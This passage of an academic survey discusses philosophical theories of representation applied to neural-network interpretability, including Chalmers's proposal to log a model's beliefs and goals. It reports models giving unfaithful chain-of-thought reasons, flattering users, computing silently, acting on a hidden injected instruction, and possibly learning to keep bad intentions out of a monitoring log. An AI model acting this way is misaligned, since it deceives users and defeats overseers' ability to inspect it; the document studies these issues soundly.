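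In the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not. Then $d_1$ = 0 and $d_2$ = 1, so $y$ = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the network correctly answers "no". If we then run the network on (1, 1, 1, 1), where both pairs match, and copy its values for $h_3$ and $h_4$ into the first run, $d_2$ becomes 0, so $y$ = 0 and the answer becomes "yes". The algorithm's answer changes in the same way if someone sets $B_2$ to "match". The two hidden units also meet all three of Harding's criteria, since after the copying they misrepresent the second pair and cause a wrong answer.

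Geiger and a different group of colleagues had shown in 2024 that a network trained on this task carries out the same algorithm. They could not find the algorithm by sorting the units into groups, but they found it after rotating the activity of a layer, the same operation that made most of the concepts disappear in the network dissection study.

The method becomes too permissive if any translation is allowed. Imagine a circuit that checks the first pair and separately computes the final answer from all four inputs at once, without ever checking the second pair by itself. The final answer is "yes" exactly when the two checks agree, so anyone who knows $B_1$ and the answer can work out $B_2$. A translation can thus "find" $B_2$ in a circuit that has no such step. Sutter and colleagues proved more generally in 2025 that, under fairly weak assumptions, some translation will map any algorithm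 for a task onto any network that performs the task.

Geiger and colleagues accept a contrived translation when the aim is only to explain one precisely defined behaviour, because people can still learn from it how to control the network. They want more when an explanation has to predict what a system will do in new cases. For example, a child who has really learned the three-step algorithm with shapes and faces should also manage with arrows that point up or down. A contrived translation gives no reason to expect this, but one that follows how the system itself works might. Geiger and colleagues think this may justify allowing only linear translations, such as rotations.

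Allowing only simple translations seems the right response, but then mathematics alone cannot determine what a network represents. In the Othello case, an unrestricted translation would make BLACK as good a description as MINE. The preference for MINE depends on the assumption that networks read their own states in simple ways, an empirical claim with some known exceptions. Small networks trained to repeat sequences, for instance, store symbols in a form that no linear translation recovers.

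### Whether language models meet the conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein asked whether language models satisfy the main theories of representation. They considered five conditions:

- **Information.** Probes can read many facts from a model's activity, such as the board in Othello or whether a noun is singular or plural.
- **Causal power.** Changing these states changes the output. For example, a model that reads "I ate these" should favour "apples", and should switch to "apple" if someone edits the state for "these" from plural to singular.
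- **Reasoning that makes sense.** The states should lead to one another as ordinary reasoning would. A network trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, first memorised answers but later learned to place the numbers on a circle and add the angles.
- **Structure.** Relations among the states should mirror relations in the world. GPT-3, after seeing examples of only some directions in a grid of symbols, could name the others, even when the researchers had rotated the grid. It did something similar with colours.
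- **Selection.** Training has to have given the states their function.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet all five and have robust inner representations. They think the evidence is inconclusive about whether the models are stably disposed to act, which determines whether the models also have beliefs and desires.

The case for each condition is reasonable, but the evidence comes from different systems. The board game and addition studies each used a separate small network, the study of directions used only GPT-3's written output, and the best evidence about geography came from probes on Llama 2, a later model. Even if these results are all correct, they don't show a single state that meets all five conditions. The third condition is the weakest. Adding angles is a real method of addition, but it isn't how most people would explain their own sums. Goldstein and Levinstein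 themselves cite Vafa and colleagues (2024), who found that models can do well on the usual tests while their inner models vary in coherence.

Knowing that models of this kind have representations does little to explain a particular output. A bank that wants such an explanation needs evidence about the specific internal state it is asking about.

### Content that depends on the surroundings

Even complete access to a network may not reveal what its states are about. Externalists hold that content depends partly on a thinker's environment or history, and Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue in *Making AI Intelligible* that this is also true of machines. In their example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage after a program called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network's roughly 150,000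 connections, but this doesn't answer her question. The relevant fact is that the designers trained the program on old credit cases. With other data, the same starting program might have learned to predict people's favourite films.

The example doesn't quite prove the point, because a network trained on films would have different weights and so different inner workings. But Othello provides a case in which the inner workings are the same. Turning the board through 180 degrees leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged but swaps tile A4 with H5. If someone had recorded the games with the board turned this way, the set of possible records would be identical, so training could produce a network with the same weights. A state that represents a disc on A4 in the first network would represent one on H5 in the second, even though no probe or intervention could distinguish the two networks.

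In his 2025 paper on interpretability, Chalmers replies by appealing to narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. The two Othello networks share a narrow content, roughly "there is a disc of mine on the tile that this symbol names", and this is enough to explain their predictions. In ordinary cases too, how things seem to someone usually explains their behaviour, and a difference in distant surroundings doesn't change how things seem to them.

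Chalmers's reply works for predicting outputs, but it does not answer Lucie's question, which is about her creditworthiness and not the role of a number in a program. But externalism need not make explanation impossible, because researchers can look at more than the weights. They can use the table that links symbols to tiles to tell which tile a state is about, and the training records to see what SmartCredit learned from. Cappelen and Dever propose adapting externalist theories, which philosophers designed for people, so that they also fit machines.

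If ethnicity and the odd property always went together in the bank's training data, the bank can't tell from the model's history which of them the state represents. It would still have to test the model by varying one without the other.

### Whether a language model's content is second-hand

SmartCredit learned by imitating human assessors' scores. On a teleological theory, its output may mean "an assessor would give Lucie 550" rather than "Lucie is a poor risk", because training rewarded agreement with the assessors whether or not they were right.

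*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper for a 2026 conference, raises this worry about current AI systems in general, because they are trained on texts and photographs that people produced and so have almost entirely indirect contact with the world. The paper distinguishes three options. Existing theories of representation might apply to these systems unchanged, which it considers unlikely. The theories might apply with adjustments, but then someone has to show that indirect contact is enough, and that training selects states for tracking the world rather than what people say about it. Or machines might need a new theory, which could turn out to be an adjusted version of an existing one, or too different to justify borrowing the methods of cognitive science.

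Goldstein and Levinstein answer the part of the worry about contact by noting that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model. They add that a representation need not be in direct contact with its object, since a barometer represents a coming storm although the storm does not cause the reading. They also point out that many models now process images, though the conference paper counts photographs as second-hand sources.

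The part about selection is harder to answer. Predicting text rewards a model for tracking what people write. What people write is usually accurate, so a model that tracks where cities are will predict sentences about travel better. Where a common belief is false, however, the model is rewarded for tracking the belief instead of the fact. This doesn't mean that all of a model's states represent only what people say, but it suggests asking the question for each state separately. One could collect cases where the facts differ from the usual descriptions and check which the state tracks. If a state that supposedly represents "this is true" is also active for popular myths, then "people say this" is a better label.

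A program generated the 20 million games used to train the Othello network, and nobody played them on a physical board. The network's states could be about only the positions that the lists of moves determine under the rules. On a strict causal theory, the clearest known example of representation in a language model therefore has no ordinary object. That seems a better reason to doubt the theory than the example, because people also think about positions in games that nobody has played.

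### Whether explanation needs a theory of content

In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal encoding of the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that this notion is weaker than the one philosophers use and that researchers sometimes conflate the two. Its main target is the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of 2024, the claim that large models come to share one representation because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence is that different models increasingly encode the same inputs as similar to each other. But two models can do this without either having states that are about anything in particular. A follow-up study found that much of the similarity between models disappeared after correcting for the greater number of chances for accidental matches in larger models.

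The criticism is sound for evidence that only compares similarities, and for everyday reports that a probe has "found a representation" when no intervention supports them. It is weaker against the Othello experiments, which identify a vehicle, show what the network does with it and induce errors in it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* accordingly adopts a version of Harding's criteria for its own definition and requires an explanation to match a model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

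One could also use the notion of representation without first defining it. Harding comes close to this by presenting her criteria as building blocks rather than necessary and sufficient conditions, so that people with different theories of content can use the same tests. Much of science proceeds this way, and the Othello researchers learned a good deal without choosing between Dretske's and Millikan's theories. The approach is a problem only where the theories disagree about a particular state, as they do about SmartCredit's output. The tests can then give the same result on either reading, and someone has to say which kind of content the explanation needs.

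Others accept that states need content but deny that content requires reference, meaning a link to particular things in the world. According to Geiger and colleagues, some defenders of use-based theories, including Piantadosi and Hill (2022), think that a state's role may be all there is to its content. In causal abstraction, the algorithm for comparing pairs explains why certain hidden units mean "match", but only because Geiger and colleagues assumed from the start that the inputs stand for shapes and faces. Without that assumption, the units' role still makes them mean that two inputs are the same, but it doesn't determine what the inputs are about. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to know why the network answered "yes", but Lucie needs more, because she can contest the claim that she is a poor risk only if the number is about her.

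## From concepts to beliefs and goals: Chalmers's proposal of 2025 and the replies

A bank may know that a state inside its model represents refusing loans to Hispanic American applicants, but not whether the model expects these refusals or has them as a goal. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers argues that an explanation of an AI system must capture this difference. He calls the search for a system's concepts "conceptual interpretability" and the search for its beliefs, goals and similar states "propositional interpretability".

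### Why a list of active concepts is not enough

Suppose researchers find that the concepts KILL and HUMANS are both active in a system. Chalmers points out that the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Checking whether NOT is also active would distinguish these two thoughts, but even a complete list of active concepts doesn't always identify the thought. KILL, HELP, NOT and HUMANS fit both "help humans and don't kill them" and "kill humans and don't help them". This is the binding problem again.

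Someone who knows the whole proposition a system represents also needs to know the system's attitude to it. A system might represent that a war has broken out because it believes this, wants it, or is supposing it to work out what would follow. As with the two people in front of the white cup, someone who doesn't know the attitude can't tell what will happen next.

Many people doubt that machines believe or want anything, so Chalmers proposes "generalised propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. A thermostat has them in a minimal form, since it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70. The content need not be sentence-like. A mouse's inner map of a maze represents where things are, and one can describe its content as the set of possible worlds, or ways the world could be, in which the map is accurate.

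This is why Chalmers says his programme needs no language of thought. The log consists of sentences, but the states it describes could be maps or patterns of activity without separate parts. The system's design doesn't have to be built around beliefs and desires either. He thinks people would still explain one another in terms of beliefs and desires even if their brains turned out to be networks that weren't built around them. He therefore keeps Fodor's claims about content and attitudes, but leaves open whether the representations have parts.

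Sets of possible worlds can't distinguish one necessary truth from another, though. "2 + 2 = 4" and "7 is prime" are true in every possible world, so they have the same content on this view. A log for a system that does mathematics would need a finer-grained account of content.

### What a thought log would contain

A thought logging system would produce a running list of a network's attitudes from a full description of the network, including its weights, its current activity and perhaps some facts about its surroundings. In a very simple example from Chalmers, a chess-playing system has the goal of winning. It judges, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. It then has the goal of making that move, and makes it.

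Chalmers also borrows a format that the philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1974. Each entry gives the attitude, its strength, the time, and a sentence that expresses the proposition. Some contents may not be expressible in any human language, and Chalmers expects that these would need new notation.

Chalmers treats two extensions as improvements on the basic log. "Reason logging" would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped to produce it, and "mechanism logging" would record which parts of the network were responsible. But the links between attitudes seem essential, as they were for the person who wanted a red cup and believed there was paint in the shed. A chess program's log could contain both the goal and the judgement even if the program moved the queen for some other reason.

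### Causal tracing and the Eiffel Tower

Kevin Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing in 2022 to find where a language model keeps a fact. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, they used a model called GPT-J and proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", recorded its internal activity, and checked that it continued with "Paris".
2. They ran it again but corrupted the activity for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answered "Paris".
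3. They repeated the corrupted run many times, each time restoring the original activity in one place, to see which places brought "Paris" back.

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 in the original run and 0.1 in the corrupted one. If restoring a single middle layer raises it to 0.6, that layer recovers 0.5 of the 0.8 that was lost. Unsurprisingly, restoring the last layer at the last word, just before the output, had the largest effect. Restoring a middle layer typically had the next largest.

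The researchers then adjusted the middle layer until the model answered "Rome". The change carried over to related questions, and the model advised anyone who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to travel to Rome. This looks like changing a belief, because a person who came to believe the tower was in Rome would give the same advice.

Chalmers reports that later tests were less encouraging. The edited model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and models edited in this way handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately. A person who believes that the tower is in Rome can use that belief whether the question is about the tower or about Rome. The researchers may therefore have changed something closer to a link from one phrase to another than to a belief about a tower and a city.

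The method is also a slow way to produce log entries, because tracing each fact takes many simulations. Somebody has to think of the fact first, so the method can't find an entry that nobody expected. No one has shown that it works for goals, although Chalmers suggests trying it on sentences such as "My goal is that ...".

### Binding a name to a country

Probes can also detect propositions. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues gave a model short texts about a small imaginary world and trained probes to tell from the model's activity whether, for example, the chest contained the key. This method needs a separate probe for each proposition, so covering every proposition about which of 100 people lives in which of 100 countries would take 10,000 probes.

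Jiahai Feng and colleagues found a more economical method in 2024. Their "propositional probes" assemble a proposition from its parts. Suppose the model has read that Bob lives in Peru and Alice lives in Laos. One probe finds the names and another finds the countries. A third, the binding probe, checks which name goes with which country. It relies on an earlier finding by Feng and Jacob Steinhardt that the activity for each word is roughly the sum of a vector for the word and a vector that works as a tag:

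$$Z_{\text{Bob}}=f(\text{Bob})+b_1,\quad Z_{\text{Peru}}=f(\text{Peru})+b_1,\quad Z_{\text{Alice}}=f(\text{Alice})+b_2,\quad Z_{\text{Laos}}=f(\text{Laos})+b_2$$

If the tags are $b_1$ = (1, 0) and $b_2$ = (0, 1), multiplying Bob's tag by Peru's gives 1, and multiplying it by Laos's gives 0. The probe's output is therefore that Bob lives in Peru. The probes, which Feng and colleagues had trained on simple template sentences, also worked on short stories. When a hidden instruction in the text led the model to answer falsely, the probes still recovered the facts stated in the text. A log should show cases like this, where the model registered one thing and wrote another.

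In *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, a draft reply to Chalmers, Tsvetkov denies that this shows propositions inside the model. She distinguishes associative binding, in which separate items share a tag, from structural binding, which combines them into a single representation. Putting the same folder label on two files doesn't merge them. In her view, the model contains tagged concepts, and the researchers' probe puts the proposition together. She makes the same point about the probes for the Othello board and the key in the chest.

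The folder analogy is not enough to support her conclusion. A library can keep its list of readers in one file and its list of loans in another, linked only by card numbers, and still have a record of who borrowed what. The important question is whether the model uses the tags. If swapping the tags of Peru and Laos makes the model answer that Bob lives in Laos, the tags perform the function of binding. Feng and Steinhardt reported in 2023 that interventions of this kind do change a model's answers. The arrangement also meets one of Fodor's requirements that Smolensky's grids did not meet, because the vectors for Bob and Peru are both physically present.

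Tsvetkov makes a better point in a footnote, which is that nothing in the scheme stands for the relation. Bob and Peru share a tag, but LIVES IN has no vector of its own. In Feng's experiments, the researchers knew that a link between a person and a country meant residence. A harder test would use a text in which Bob was born in Peru, lives in Laos and is afraid of flying to Chile. If the tags link Bob to all three countries in the same way, the model must encode the difference somewhere else. Until researchers find it, they are supplying part of the log entry "Bob lives in Laos" themselves.

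How much this matters also depends on what a proposition is. Tsvetkov assumes that propositions have concepts as parts. If they are instead sets of possible worlds, a collection of tagged vectors can have the right content without forming a unit. She replies that nobody can assess generalised attitudes until Chalmers says exactly what it takes to have one. He admits that this remains to be done.

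### Looking for the attitude

Propositional probes find what a model takes a text to state, which is at best something like belief. Other researchers have looked for states that might correspond to an attitude. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in models' activity that controls whether they comply with a request or refuse it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found another that seems to separate statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. One could hope to log "wants to refuse" or "believes" whenever the corresponding direction is active.

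Tsvetkov doubts that attitudes correspond so neatly to states. Later work replaced the single refusal direction with a cone of directions, some of which may reflect different grounds for refusing, such as following a policy or being a responsible assistant. She also argues that superposition makes the directions overlap. A single state could then be aligned with both "I believe that Alice admires Bob" and "I desire to visit Peru", and the number of possible readings would be practically unlimited.

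A small calculation suggests that she overstates this. Suppose the belief about Alice has the direction (1, 0) and the desire to visit Peru has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the activity is (5, 0), its dot products with the two directions are 5 and 3, so on a crude reading both attitudes are present. But the belief alone accounts for all of the activity, and the 3 arises only because the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder would favour this simpler reading. Such readings can be wrong, so an experiment should then check whether the model does anything to bring about a visit to Peru.

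Sparse autoencoders have a different limitation as a basis for thought logs. Chalmers likes that they produce features nobody specified in advance, so one could run them continuously and log whatever is active. But the result would be mostly a log of concepts, since no list of features could include one for every proposition. The log would also mix concepts with other things. A feature labelled "sycophancy" is active when Claude flatters people, but a person can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may not represent that concept.

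### Chains of thought as a ready-made log

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The steps are already sentences and sometimes mention goals and probabilities, so in the best case they would be a thought log that needs no probes.

For this to work, the text has to reflect what produced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often give false reasons for their answers. In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found the same problem without using prompts designed to mislead the models. When asked in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, a model would sometimes answer "yes" to both and argue plausibly for each, so at least one of those arguments can't have been the real reason.

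Arithmetic gives another example. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite 2025 work by Anthropic researchers in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little resemblance to how it had actually added them. Research on other models suggests what an accurate account might contain. Tsvetkov describes a unit that responds to subtractions whose answers usually lie between 150 and 180, and that directly makes the model more likely to output numbers in this range. A model that combines many such rules of thumb isn't using any method taught in schools.

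In the arithmetic case, the model explained its answer after giving it. When a model writes a chain of thought before answering, it takes its earlier steps as input, so the answer can depend on them. If altering a step changes the answer, that step was a cause of the answer and belongs in the log. But even a chain made up entirely of such steps can be incomplete.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a model can work something out while writing about something else. Researchers at Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compute 3² − 2 silently while it wrote an unrelated sentence. According to Dehaene and colleagues, a state inside the model stood for 9 and then for 7, although neither number appeared in the text. Someone who read only the model's output would not have known that it was calculating.

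### The words a model is ready to say

That experiment comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the closest thing so far to a running log of a large model's thoughts. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, most of what the brain processes stays in specialised systems, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a workspace that makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues investigate whether language models have a small set of representations that they can report, hold in mind and reason with, and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

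To find these, the researchers measured how each internal state affects what the model is likely to say, now or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activity in layer $\ell$ at word $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the activity in the last layer at the same word or a later one. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

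The derivative measures how much a small change in the earlier activity would alter the later activity. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts, which removes the effects of any particular text and leaves the model's general disposition to output a word. $W_U$ is the part of the model that turns the last layer's activity into a score for each word in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words for each layer and position.

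An older method applied $W_U$ directly to the earlier layers, which works only if all layers use the same code. Suppose an early layer represents France by its first number and Spain by its second, while the last layer does the opposite. The activity (2, 0) in the early layer then means France, but the older method would decode it as Spain. Multiplying by $J_\ell$ turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), which means France in the last layer's code.

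The lens often listed words that appeared in neither the text nor the answer. When the model counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done". When it received fabricated search results, the list included "fake" and "injection". For a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". The lens gave mostly noise for the first third of the layers and little except the next word for the last few.

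The researchers tested what these states do by swapping one word's direction for another's. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and "franc" instead of "peseta" when asked for the currency used before the euro. One state therefore served several purposes, as a concept should. Anthropic's summary gives a similar example, in which "France" can lead to a capital, a currency or a continent. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a different model.

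This is strong evidence that the states affect the model's reasoning, but the words identify only concepts, not beliefs or goals. "Trick" could be active because the model intends a trick or because it has noticed one. The researchers already knew which was true of the model trained to write malicious code, but a safety team studying an ordinary model would face the problem in Chalmers's example of KILL and HUMANS. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary, although the researchers are working on extensions to phrases.

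The Spanish passage is a harder case, because after the swap the model answered that the passage was French but continued it in Spanish. A log entry that the model judges the passage to be French predicts its answers to questions but not the continuation, and an entry for Spanish does the reverse, so neither describes the whole model. The states the lens reads account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer, so such a log covers the processing that the model can talk about and omits much of what the model does.

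Training can change these states too. The researchers trained the model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared on the list in uninterrupted conversations, where the model also behaved better. Removing those states largely undid the improvement, so they contributed to it. But training on a log used to catch bad intentions is risky, because a model could learn to keep such intentions out of the log. Chalmers concedes that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade thought logging.

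### Whether beliefs and goals are the right categories

A system can have generalised attitudes without having a mind, so the objection that machines have no minds doesn't rule out attributing these attitudes to them. But if a thermostat has them, showing that a language model does too establishes little. Chalmers treats whether machines have genuine beliefs as a separate project, which seems right when the aim is to predict what a system will do.

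Another objection is that belief and desire are crude categories even for people, as Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued, and may fit machines worse. Chalmers expects the categories to change and the psychological laws to differ between machines and people. But he thinks one principle will survive: a system will do what it believes will bring about what it wants. He regards this as part of what "want" and "believe" mean.

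The principle is useful only if beliefs are stable enough to combine with goals. When a model's answer depends on the wording of the question, Chalmers compares the model to a person who only half believes something, and suggests that its beliefs may be relative to a context. That seems right for the model with the Spanish passage. But each log entry for such a belief has to include the contexts in which it holds, and a log with many such qualifications will be much harder to read than the chess example.

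One could also explain everything a network does by its algorithm, without mentioning beliefs. Chalmers accepts that such an explanation would often predict better, but he replies that people may be unable to follow it, that it would not tell them why the system acted, and that it would leave out what different systems have in common. Two chess programs with quite different algorithms may both move the queen to f8 because they are trying to win and the move wins. This is a good reason to want both kinds of explanation, provided that the explanation in terms of beliefs doesn't hide something important.

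### What a log can hide

A log of a system's beliefs can fail to show how the system gets from one belief to another. Suppose two networks both say "p or q" is true. One has stored "p or q" as a fact. The other has stored only p, and when asked about "p or q", it looks up p and applies a general rule of logic. The ordinary test for a standing belief is whether the system would agree if asked. By that test, both networks believe "p or q", and the log is the same for both.

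Let p be "the shop is open on Mondays" and q be "the shop is open on Sundays". If someone tells both networks that p is false, the second no longer has any reason to say that the shop is open on one of those days, but the first may go on saying it. The difference in mechanism therefore matters for predicting behaviour, and a log that omits this difference would be misleading.

Reason logging handles this example because the second network's entry for "p or q" would have a link from p and the first network's would not. But the links have to describe real causal steps inside the network, so someone has to find those steps first. An accurate log therefore depends on some of the algorithmic research it was supposed to be an alternative to.

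The same example shows why a complete log would never end. If a system believes p, it arguably has a standing belief in "p or q" for every q, including "the shop is open on Mondays or the moon is made of cheese". Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes, significant ones, or those that match a query. Tsvetkov finds problems with each option. A log of active attitudes would miss a stereotype encoded in the weights, which can skew a model's answers without any active thought about it. A log of significant attitudes could miss one that matters only through its small effects on many others. And if researchers query the model itself, its answers may be false.

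The problem of endless logs seems less serious than she suggests. Fodor's answer to the zebra example, to count only states that play a causal role, works here too. Any output has finitely many causes inside the network, and a log that explains the output needs to include only those. Tsvetkov also considers that networks may use shortcuts and never draw most of the conclusions that follow from what they believe, which would shorten the log further.

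The stereotype is a better objection. Weights can affect an answer only through the activity they produce, so there is relevant activity to find when the network answers. But that activity may only make "he" more likely after "doctor", without any state that represents the claim that doctors are men. In Fodor's terms, the network would then conform to a rule without representing it. Omitting this from a log would be even worse than wrongly recording it as a belief, so a useful log needs a separate kind of entry for rules that a system follows but doesn't represent.

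### Whether there is only one log to recover

Chalmers places his project in a tradition called radical interpretation. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and nothing about his mind, and asked how we could work out his mental states from those facts. Donald Davidson, who had introduced the idea in 1973, allowed the interpreter only a person's behaviour. Chalmers's version starts from the computational facts about a machine. Lewis's task was imaginary because nobody has full knowledge of a brain, but researchers can record everything that happens inside a network.

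*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, raises an old difficulty for this tradition. Interpreters choose the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what someone does. Quine and Davidson saw that several incompatible choices may make equally good sense of the same behaviour. If this is true of a machine, there is no unique log to recover, and a thought logging system's output depends partly on choices its designers made in advance.

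The chess program illustrates the problem. Let $u(a,W)$ be the value to the program of making move $a$ if its attack works, and $u(a,N)$ the value if the attack fails. If it gives the attack a probability of 0.8, the expected value of the move is

$$0.8\,u(a,W)+0.2\,u(a,N)$$

Now suppose instead that it gives the attack a probability of only 0.4, but cares twice as much about everything that happens if the attack works and a third as much about everything that happens if it fails. The expected value is then

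$$0.4\times 2u(a,W)+0.6\times\tfrac{1}{3}u(a,N)=0.8\,u(a,W)+0.2\,u(a,N)$$

The two descriptions match on every possible move, so nobody could choose between them by watching the program play. Yet one log would record the program as confident and the other as gambling.

The conference paper concludes that one must either give up this way of assigning attitudes or defend strict constraints, such as ideal rationality, that single out one assignment. In the chess case, a modest constraint is enough. On the second description, the program values a draw six times as much if its attack works as if it fails. There is little reason to accept this if the training gave every draw the same reward.

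Causal constraints are better, and researchers can apply them because, unlike Davidson's interpreter, they can look inside the machine. A state that represents how likely the attack is to succeed should change when someone adds a defender to the board, but not when someone retrains the program to prefer draws. The state that represents the value of a draw should change with the retraining but not with the added defender. If the first state is at 0.8 in positions where the attack then succeeds about 80% of the time, this also favours the first description. Both states should play the same roles in other decisions. Harding's tests for representation already cover part of this, but they would have to distinguish two attitudes as well as two contents.

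Some freedom would remain in how to write the log. One log could measure the value of winning on a scale from 0 to 1 and another on a scale from 0 to 100, but this would only be a difference of units, like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The freedom is harmful only if one log records a desire for something dangerous where another records a mere expectation of it. Telling desires from expectations requires experiments that change evidence and goals independently. That is feasible for a chess program, but causal tracing, propositional probes and the Jacobian lens do not yet do it for the goals of a language model.

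Ideal rationality would be the wrong constraint for such models anyway. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on routes through Manhattan, and it gave correct directions. But the street map they reconstructed from those directions contained impossible streets and junctions that don't exist. An interpreter who assumed the network was rational would have credited it with an accurate map of the city, because that makes the best sense of its directions. The interpreter would then have wrongly predicted what the network would do when a road was closed.
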